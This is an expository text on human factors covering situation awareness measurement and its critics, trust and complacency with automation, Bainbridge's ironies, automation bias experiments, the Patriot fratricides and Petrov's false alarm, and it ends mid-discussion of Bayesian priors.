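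To study this, the researchers use transcripts of people at work to draw networks of the concepts they mention, marking who used each one and when. The networks show where information went but not, by themselves, whether it was correct. A team that confidently passes around a wrong height will still produce a network that looks normal.

Endsley objects to calling equipment aware. The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed the letters DR, but it is odd to say that the receiver was aware that it had lost the satellites. The disagreement is partly about words, but Stanton's version has a practical advantage because it directs an investigator to where information failed to pass from the receiver in the chart room to the people on the bridge. Endsley's version is better for establishing what the officer of the watch believed, and an investigator needs to know both.

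### Three ways of measuring awareness

Endsley devised the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "Which aircraft are below their assigned height?" The experimenter then scores each reply as right or wrong against the simulator's record.

The pause may disturb the task, and the questions may test memory rather than awareness, since a controller can know where to find an aircraft's altitude without remembering it. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley tested the method's validity and intrusiveness in two studies and concluded that the interruptions did not disturb the task. Even if she is right, the method needs a simulator or a task that someone can safely stop.

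Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the task running and the displays visible. An air traffic controller, for example, gets a signal that a question is waiting. When she accepts it, the experimenter asks something like "Which of these two aircraft will reach the crossing first?" and times her answer. The idea is that someone who understands the situation can answer quickly because she either knows the answer or knows where to look. But a busy controller will put off accepting, so the experimenter tends to question her in quieter moments. The question may also alert her to a conflict she had missed, and a fast answer may only mean that she responds quickly in general.

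The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves. R. M. Taylor developed it with aircrew around 1990. In its short form they give three ratings from 1 to 7, for the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is

awareness = U − (D − S)

Suppose the controller sees the jet's descent and finds the next minute hard. She rates demand 6, supply 4 and understanding 5, which gives a score of 3. A colleague at the same screen misses the jet and finds the session easy. He rates demand 3, supply 5 and understanding 6, which gives a score of 8. SART measures how each of them felt, which is sometimes useful, but people cannot report what they never noticed.

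SAGAT and SPAM avoid this problem by comparing answers with a record of the truth, though someone still has to choose the questions. Hitchcock was uneasy about scoring an operator's picture of the situation by how far it differs from the experimenter's. His example was altitude, which can mean height above sea level or height above the ground. An aircraft 7,000 feet above sea level may be only 2,000 feet above a plateau. The experimenter can manage this difficulty by specifying which height is meant, but it is harder to decide whether height was the right thing to ask about. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, objects on similar grounds to treating the mind and the situation as separate things to be compared. He prefers to treat the mind as a means of adapting to the demands of a situation.

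### Does awareness predict performance?

The most extensive case for these tests is Endsley's (2021) *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, which covers 243 studies. She first examined sensitivity, meaning whether scores changed when an experimenter changed something that should affect awareness, such as the display or the training. SAGAT was sensitive in 94 per cent of cases, SPAM in 64 per cent, and other questions asked during the task in 73 per cent. She also concluded that SAGAT does not depend too heavily on memory. She reported that scores correlated with performance at an average of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

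How Endsley selected the data undermines these results. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined the papers behind her performance figures. She gave a paper full marks for prediction if at least one of its results was statistically significant in the expected direction, even if nine others were not. When she averaged the correlations, she left out every result that was not at least close to significant.

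The papers had a median of 24 participants, and with 24 people a correlation has to be about 0.27 before it comes close to significance. With such a filter, weaker correlations could not enter the average, so the average could not be low. The scores for prediction have the same fault. If the true correlation is 0.29, an experiment with 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of finding it significant, and a paper that reports three such results has about a 79 per cent chance that at least one is significant. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because this calculation assumes that the three results are independent, and results from the same participants rarely are. It would still rise with each extra result reported.

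Endsley's reason for the selection was that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, since knowing the jet's height should not make the controller's radio calls any clearer. But she used the results to judge which measures were relevant, when she could have judged this from the task beforehand. Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 reported results from 38 of her papers and found an average of 0.29. They add that her sensitivity scores used the same "at least one" rule, so the 94 per cent for SAGAT also needs caution.

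Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) also carried out a meta-analysis, based on a systematic search. It covered ten measures of situation awareness and 678 results from 77 papers.

| Analysis | Results included | Average correlation | Plausible range for a single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Significant or nearly significant ones only | 0.46 (overall, as Bakdash and colleagues calculate it) | Not available |
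| Bakdash and colleagues, the same literature | 241, from 38 papers | 0.29 | −0.19 to 0.66 |
| Bakdash, systematic search | 678, from 77 papers | 0.26 | −0.15 to 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that measured awareness accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in performance. This estimate may be a little high, because Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 further results in the 38 papers from Endsley's review that the experimenters had evidently obtained but either left out or described only as not significant.

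A more recent review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies and again found that situation awareness has, on average, a moderate positive association with performance. The size of the association varies so much that we can't assume it holds for a particular task, and in some tasks it may be absent or even reversed.

The weak average has several possible explanations. In Endsley's own theory, good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. Asking two dozen people a few questions also gives a noisy measure, and noise lowers correlations. Or awareness, as these tests define it, may matter less to ordinary performance than its supporters think. The meta-analyses do not settle which is right.

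### The charge of circularity

Just before dawn on 27 August 2006, Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and the crash killed 49 of the 50 people aboard. The NTSB listed the pilots' irrelevant conversation during the taxi as a contributing factor, finding that it had led to a loss of "positional awareness".

John Flach had warned against explanations of this form as circular in 1995. Here, the takeoff from the wrong runway is used as evidence that the crew had lost awareness, and the lost awareness is then used to explain the takeoff. Flach argued that an explanation needs evidence of the cause apart from the effect it is supposed to explain, and that investigators who speak of lost awareness have no such evidence. If both claims are true, the phrase only redescribes the accident in more technical language.

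Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the charge to other popular terms, including complacency. They use "folk model" to mean an explanation that substitutes one label for another instead of breaking the problem into parts that can be examined. Such a model cannot be disproved, because an investigator can find lost awareness behind any error. People then apply it far beyond the setting where it began. Some writing in the field is open to this criticism. Gilson and colleagues wrote that the loss of situational awareness had "resulted in" accidents as different as Three Mile Island and the crash of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 in the Everglades. At Three Mile Island, the staff took an unlit lamp to mean that a valve was shut, and calling this "loss of awareness" leaves out the details that make the explanation useful.

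Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They agree that a cause needs independent evidence, but say that such evidence exists. An experimenter can measure awareness before anyone makes a mistake, by comparing what operators say with the true state of the simulation. They also argue that awareness is distinct from performance and from other concepts such as attention and workload. Operators of a highly automated plant may do their job well while everything runs normally, yet have very little idea of what the plant is doing. Their poor awareness shows in their answers to questions about the plant long before it shows in their work, and it matters when something fails.

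This reply holds for laboratory studies. The low correlations partly support it, since a test that only measured performance under another name would correlate almost perfectly with performance. They also show that the claim "better awareness brings better performance" can be disproved, provided that researchers count the results that contradict it. Endsley's filter would have made the claim very hard to disprove, which is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint.

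The reply is much weaker for accident reports, because nobody froze the flight at Lexington to question the pilots. Sometimes a recording can provide the evidence instead. During the take-off run, the cockpit voice recorder captured the first officer remarking that it was weird to have no lights on the runway, and the captain agreeing. Their exchange is evidence, independent of the crash, that they had seen the lights were off. They had not concluded that they were on the wrong runway. In Endsley's terms this is a failure at level 2, an explanation that could have turned out to be false.

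Sidney Dekker and three colleagues replied to Parasuraman's group in 2010. They argued that a large number of experiments does not show that a concept corresponds to anything in people's heads, since researchers who share a definition will produce consistent results. In 2014, Joost de Winter proposed a compromise in which researchers would treat such concepts as operational, so that "situation awareness" would mean only whatever a given test measures. Dekker rejected this in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). His example was a model that links complacency to biased attention and lost awareness, which he considered circular in the way Flach had described. If the term only named a test score, researchers would not be justified in using it to explain a crash.

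Dekker also objects on moral grounds. According to *The danger of losing situation awareness*, practitioners now face accusations of "losing situation awareness" in investigations, inquests and court cases, and the researchers who supplied the phrase share responsibility for this. The harm he describes gives researchers a reason to say plainly what the term cannot support, but it does not show that the concept is false, because a sound concept can also do damage in court.

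### Who decides what the operator should have known?

The hindsight objection would remain even if investigators could prove what an operator believed. To say that the operator lacked awareness, they must compare what he knew with what he should have known. After an accident, they know the outcome and can pick out the facts that would have prevented it. The operator had those facts mixed in with many others, and nothing marked them as important. Dekker therefore thinks "loss of situation awareness" measures the difference between what the investigator knows now and what the operator knew then.

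*Perspectives on Human Error* gives an early example from US military flying accidents in the 1940s. Investigators could show that the aircraft had been flyable and that the pilot had the necessary data in front of him. They concluded that he was the cause because he was the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied how pilots read instruments and handled controls, and found systematic reasons for the mistakes. For example, the altimeters of the time had several pointers on one dial. A pilot could work out his height from them, but the design made mistakes easy, and pilots often misread the height by a thousand feet or more.

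This objection holds only if the standard comes from the outcome. In a SAGAT experiment it usually does not, because the experimenter asks experienced operators what the task requires and writes the questions before the session. Rules and training can also supply a standard for real operations. The day before the Lexington crash, any pilot would have agreed that a crew must know which runway it is on, so it is not hindsight to say that these pilots lacked that knowledge.

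It would be hindsight to say that the missing lights should have alerted the crew, because runway lights fail and airports switch them off for repairs. An investigator who claims that the missing lights were a clear warning needs to know how other crews respond to an unlit runway, preferably by testing pilots in a simulator without telling them what to expect. Investigators can often judge what a person needed to know by a standard that existed before the accident, but they nearly always compile the list of clues he "missed" afterwards.

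Endsley replied in 2015 that her critics had misunderstood her model. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because she has always kept awareness separate from performance and devised a way to measure awareness. It is a weaker answer to the hindsight objection, which concerns how investigators use the term, because they can misuse it even if they understand her model perfectly.

### Which uses of the term survive

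Researchers can still measure situation awareness by fixing the questions in advance and scoring the answers against ground truth. They can use the scores to compare two displays or two kinds of training, but they can't treat a better score as proof of better work. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), written for people who test new equipment, starts from the claim that higher awareness goes with better performance and fewer errors. That is true on average, but Bakdash and his co-workers warn that a change that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A tester who wants to know whether a new display makes air traffic control safer therefore has to measure how often aircraft come too close, as well as how many questions the controllers answer correctly.

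The term "situation awareness" is useful as a description when it is specific. "The controller did not know that the jet had passed 8,000 feet" identifies the person and the fact she did not know, and a recording might confirm it. "The controller lost situation awareness" could mean that she was asleep, misread a number or was certain of something false. These problems call for different remedies, and the word "lost" obscures the last one most.

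Situation awareness is hardest to defend as a concept when it is used as a cause. "She erred because she lost situation awareness" fails Flach's test unless there is evidence of her beliefs other than the error itself. A particular false belief can still be a cause. If the controller told a colleague that the jet was level at 8,000 feet, her belief explains why she did not call the pilot, provided that controllers normally call when they know an aircraft has gone below its assigned height. The investigator would then have to find out where the belief came from. The display, the colleague and her own expectations are all possible sources.

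## Trust in automation and the errors that follow from it

The NTSB blamed the grounding of the Royal Majesty partly on her officers' "overreliance" on automation, which implies that some level of reliance would have been appropriate. To judge that level, an investigator has to know how often the GPS receiver was right, what else the officers could have consulted, and how much effort a check would have taken. The judgment is easy in this case because a second position system was running nearby. It is harder when the machine works faster than the people watching it, or when the other instruments are also in doubt.

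### Trust, reliance and complacency

In a widely used 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See define *trust* as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the result is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is a behavior, such as acting on the machine's output without checking it. For example, if a frigate's software labels each contact as a merchant ship or a warship, an officer may trust the labels but still check them because his orders require it. He may also distrust the labels but rely on them because six contacts are closing at once and he has time to check only one.

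*Complacency* means checking a machine less often than one should because it seems to be working. For example, an officer using software that labels radar contacts stops comparing the labels with the radar, so he doesn't notice when the software freezes. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so repeating its errors and omissions. The officer reads "warship" and ignores the contact's low speed and merchant ship's lights. The two overlap, but automation bias concerns a particular decision rather than how he keeps watch over hours. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both to people shifting their attention from a machine that seems to be working to whatever else needs it.

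*Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches the machine's reliability in the current conditions. If the labels are right 99 per cent of the time in the open sea and 70 per cent near a harbour, an officer who relies on them equally in both places is poorly calibrated. Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting useful automation "disuse". They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how this will affect the people who work with it.

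Complacency is the hardest of these to prove. NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents defines it as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, according to MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of the research. Dekker and Hollnagel counted complacency among their folk models because an investigator can't see self-satisfaction. The British psychologist Neville Moray argued more precisely that an operator with many instruments should look least often at those that rarely fail, and that an operator who does this will sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure therefore doesn't show complacency unless someone works out how often the operator should have looked and finds that he looked less often.

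### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that these designers then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argued that automation removes the practice and involvement a person needs to do either job.

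Manual control skills are the first to fade when operators stop using them. An experienced operator in a chemical plant can change the output by hand with a few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore control the plant like a novice. He will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when controlling the plant takes more skill than usual.

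Automation can also weaken an operator's knowledge of the plant, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Even an operator with perfect skills and knowledge needs a picture of what the plant is doing now, and this takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over within seconds acts on very little information.

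Automation is hard for people to monitor. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance as evidence that nobody, however motivated, can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers may make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was installed because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, operators cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

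Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For this reason, Bainbridge asked for automatic systems that fail obviously. In February 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot held the aircraft level as it slowed and pulled to one side. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control.

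She argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. She also overstates the half-hour limit. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, the source of the claim, watchers missed more signals after half an hour but still caught most of them. One of the better pieces of field evidence on the loss of skill came much later. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This was not a randomized trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed too. The drop may also partly reflect attention rather than lost ability, because it would be surprising for skill to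 fade so quickly in doctors who had each done thousands of these examinations.

Later writers have mostly agreed with Bainbridge. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained in three fields that depend on technology, even though machines had become faster and more reliable. Its evidence is a set of case studies. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which each improvement in a machine's reliability lowers the situation awareness of the people overseeing it and makes them less able to take over. Hollnagel and Dekker applied Bainbridge's idea to their own field in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They argue that the field's usual solutions, including training, procedures and more automation, can also worsen the problems they are meant to reduce.

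### What happens when the aid fails in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the first experiments to show this kind of harm to people's performance. Forty volunteers flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on target and manage its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch those themselves.

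For some volunteers, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either about 88 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others, it switched between these levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant routine caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four fifths for those with the changing routine. When the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every malfunction, however reliable the routine was.

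This last result is the most informative. People missed malfunctions only when two other tasks competed for their attention. If the routine had made them self-satisfied, they should have missed malfunctions in the easy condition too. The result therefore fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later account better than it fits the word "complacency". The experiment's automation failed several times an hour, though, while an airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail. The effect could well be stronger in a real cockpit, but we can't estimate by how much from these numbers.

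In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied what people know when they have to take over from automation. They gave volunteers a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend a choice. The amount of automation ranged from none, through recommendations, to a program that decided everything itself. When the program failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide, and the slowdown occurred in those with low situation awareness. The loss was smaller when they had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the cause was probably the change from doing the task to watching it. The volunteers could still see the data but understood it less well, which is a failure at level 2 of Endsley's scheme.

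More automation does not always reduce awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, describes a later experiment in which thirty people controlled a simulation while the computer took over different parts of the work. Their awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because this gave them more time to look around. They recovered worst from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. So it matters which part of a task a designer automates, as well as how much.

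### Errors of omission and commission

Operators make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and a *commission error* when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both kinds of error in 1999. Skitka gives the detailed figures in *Automation*, her report to NASA.

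Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that was meant to display a message whenever they needed to press a button. The experimenters told these students that the aid might be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid displayed no message at six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

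| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited this experiment as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall than those without it, because it was usually right. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. If people behaved the same way whatever the failure rate, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy when it failed at about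 one event in five. This estimate is rough because it counts every error as equally bad, while in a real cockpit, following one wrong instruction to shut down an engine could do more harm than missing a hundred radio calls.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though, by their own estimates, they trusted it too little. On average, they believed it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time. Those who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

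Skitka also writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her correlations show the opposite. The more wrong instructions students thought the aid had given, the fewer they followed. This doesn't prove that suspicion protected them, because they answered the questionnaire afterwards, and students who had caught the aid's errors would remember more of them.

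Adding a second person did not reduce errors in a study by Skitka's group. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The pairs missed just as many events as the individuals when the aid was silent, and followed just as many wrong instructions.

Because students using a joystick differ from airline crews and risk nothing, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, in a study published in 1998. The automation falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine indicators were normal. Every pilot who got the message shut down the engine, and most later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. More experienced pilots were no safer, and did worse on some measures. Such false memories also make accident testimony harder to use, because pilots who honestly remember checking the indicators may be remembering what they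 expected to see.

### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a common way of dividing a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) used similar stages to combine the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and their workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, people with more automation tended to do worse, and their situation awareness was lower. Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action.

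Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the effect would appear outside the laboratory. In their study, licensed operators ran a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room with different degrees of automation, and they did not find the predicted trade-off. They thought the meta-analysis described simple tasks performed by people with little training, and that designers of complex plants should not rely on it. Real operators know their plant, work as a crew and have procedures for failures.

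Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study was not a proper test. They objected to Jamieson and Skraaning's choice of automation and their measure of awareness. They also noted that the study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off, and that it may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They added that the operators' own ratings did point towards the effect.

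These are fair criticisms of the claim that the effect is absent, because a small study can't establish that by finding nothing. But they don't show that the effect is present in a control room. Eighteen experiments, mostly with students, are weak evidence about people who have trained on one plant for years. Mosier's simulator study used pilots, but it only partly fills this gap because she did not vary the degree of automation. Designers can reasonably expect the trade-off and test for it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* suggests that full automation is often best for rigid tasks in which failures are rare, but few of a commander's decisions are of that kind.

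### People using AI aids

Most of these experiments used aids that applied fixed rules. Modern AI aids are right more often in many fields and provide explanations, but people still follow their wrong answers. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 46 per cent. Experience helped here, unlike in the pilots' case, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by almost half.

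In a randomized trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI that covered how to check its output, and they were free to ignore the advice and look things up elsewhere. For half of the doctors, the experimenters planted errors in the advice for three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial shows what doctors do with wrong advice, but it doesn't show how often a current model would give it, because the experimenters planted the errors.

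Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding the person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. People were evidently poor at recognizing which of the AI's answers to override. Skitka's students also failed at this, although they could check the aid against an infallible gauge.

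### Four possible outcomes

A machine's output can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or not. The table gives one case for each combination.

| | The operator follows it | The operator does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | A correct action. Patriot crews engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003. | A needless error. A Russian crew descended when their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, at Überlingen in 2002. |
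| **The machine is wrong** | A shared error. Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. | A rescue. Stanislav Petrov reported a missile warning as false in 1983. |

Cases in which automation was wrong are much better known than those in which it was right and someone ignored it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, the Russian crew received an instruction to climb from their collision-avoidance equipment, and the cargo crew received one to descend from theirs. The cargo crew followed the equipment, the Russian crew followed the controller, and the collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. Everyone would probably have lived if the Russian crew had trusted the equipment more, but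 their manuals did not make it clear enough which instruction took priority.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies each track and can recommend or start a launch. According to Cummings and colleagues, an operator must approve each launch in the semi-automatic mode, while in the automatic mode the computer launches unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds.

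On 23 March 2003, the fourth day of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to the British military inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their system sent a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

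The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. They covered many such weapons from around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base also fit them. The inquiry thought the aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had poor access to the wider picture of air traffic. In the terms used earlier for the USS Stark, the symbol was altered data, and the transponder's reply and the wider picture were lost data.

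Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. His equipment had correctly detected that a radar had locked on to him but misidentified it as hostile.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computer had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery's launchers were on standby when the false track appeared, and an officer ordered the crew to make them ready. She meant to prepare for a decision, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. This was the kind of mode confusion that Rushby's method is designed to find.

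Cummings and colleagues say that crews usually left the system in automatic mode and that people believe this caused the shootdowns. They also describe a known fault in which nearby batteries produced false targets on each other's screens, and note that 15 seconds was too short to resolve a false target or ask anyone else about it. Their explanation fits the F/A-18 much better than the Tornado. According to the British inquiry, a crew decided to fire at the Tornado after looking for more evidence. Requiring a person to approve each launch would not have saved the Tornado, because that person would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of a transponder reply.

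An Army document from 2003, quoted by Cummings and colleagues, described soldiers as "100% reliant on Patriot weapon system". In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software in a largely automatic system. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, which leave no time for discussion. The Tornado's crew died partly because soldiers did what they had been trained to do. Blaming the soldiers' attitude would overlook the people who set the criteria, wrote the training and sent a battery to war without its communications.

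The Army's trust in the Patriot had some basis. The panel reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed at least eight. But allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same war while about 60 batteries monitored the airspace, so the panel estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft.

Suppose that the software never misses a real missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for one only once in 100,000 sightings. With nine real missiles and two million sightings of friendly aircraft, it would produce nine true warnings and 20 false ones, so a crew that saw a missile symbol would be looking at a friendly aircraft about two times in three. The error rate is invented, but the same problem arises with any rare threat. An operator needs to know how often a warning is true, and he can't work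 this out from the machine's overall error rate alone, because it also depends on how many harmless objects pass by.

### Petrov's warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to pass his judgement up the chain of command, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

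He later gave several reasons. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the system was new and thought it had gone into service too early. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles so soon after launch would still have been below its horizon. He also said he had been far from certain and put the odds at about even. It is unclear what his superiors would have done with a different report, so the evidence does not establish the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war.

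### Why "trust it less" moves the errors

Trusting a machine less can increase errors if the operator cannot tell when it is wrong. It is nonetheless the natural advice after the Patriot shootdowns, just as trusting the machine more is after Überlingen. Suppose the frigate's software labels 1,000 contacts, 950 of them correctly, and the officer cannot tell which 50 are wrong. If he follows every label, he makes 50 errors. If a warning about automation bias leads him to override one label in ten at random, he will on average follow 45 wrong labels and reject 95 correct ones, for a total of 140 errors.

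The warning has reduced the errors in the bottom left of the table but added a larger number in the top right. With these numbers, overriding at random is worthwhile only if following a wrong label is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Shooting down an airliner may well be that much worse than letting a suspicious aircraft come closer, but a Patriot crew cannot assume that its errors differ by as much. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

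An officer with some idea of when the software fails can make fewer errors by checking those contacts himself, but rejecting every label at those times can make things worse. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong labels occur among 100 contacts with a weak radar signal. If he rejects all 100 of those labels, he avoids 40 errors but makes 60 new ones, for a total of 70, compared with 50 if he follows every label. A weak-signal label is eight times as likely as usual to be wrong, but it is still more likely to be right than wrong. If he instead checks those 100 contacts through binoculars and judges 90 of them correctly, his total falls to 20.

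The gain comes from the binoculars, which do not depend on the radar or its software. Calibrated trust helps the officer decide where to point them. Without such a check, even an officer who knows exactly how reliable the labels are can misuse that knowledge. If he follows a random 95 per cent of them because 95 per cent are right, he will be correct only about 90 per cent of the time.

The crew that fired on the Tornado tried an independent check, but the lack of a reply misled them. Petrov had no useful instrument to check the warning against, because the radar could not yet have detected any missiles. He compared the warning with his belief about how an American attack would begin, but he had no way to verify that belief from the bunker.

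## Mind sets: how prior expectations change the use of evidence

Stanislav Petrov later said he reported the 1983 missile warning as false partly because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. An officer who expected an attack to begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts might have reported the same warning as real.

Such expectations and a person's priorities form his mind set. Much of the writing on mind sets is about intelligence analysts and diplomats rather than ships' crews. Davis (1992), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, describes an analyst's mind set as his distilled knowledge of a subject, which he uses to make estimates when he lacks facts. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, explains the psychology of this to CIA analysts. His chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* uses "mind-set" and "mental model" as synonyms, but the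 two can differ. An officer may know how airliners behave (his mental model) and still not expect to meet one tonight (his mind set).

Suppose a warship is patrolling a strait when an unknown aircraft takes off nearby and flies towards it. The captain fires, and the aircraft turns out to be a civilian transport. An investigator who blames his "mind set" could mean any of these:

- *Strong prior*: he had reason to expect an attack, weighed the reports correctly, and concluded that the aircraft was probably hostile.
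- *Biased reading*: because he expected an attack, he misperceived the reports or gave them a meaning they did not have.
- *Low threshold*: he thought the aircraft might well be harmless, but he feared being hit far more than he feared firing by mistake.

Only a biased reading involves a mistake about the evidence.

### A strong prior

A *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to update it:

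odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

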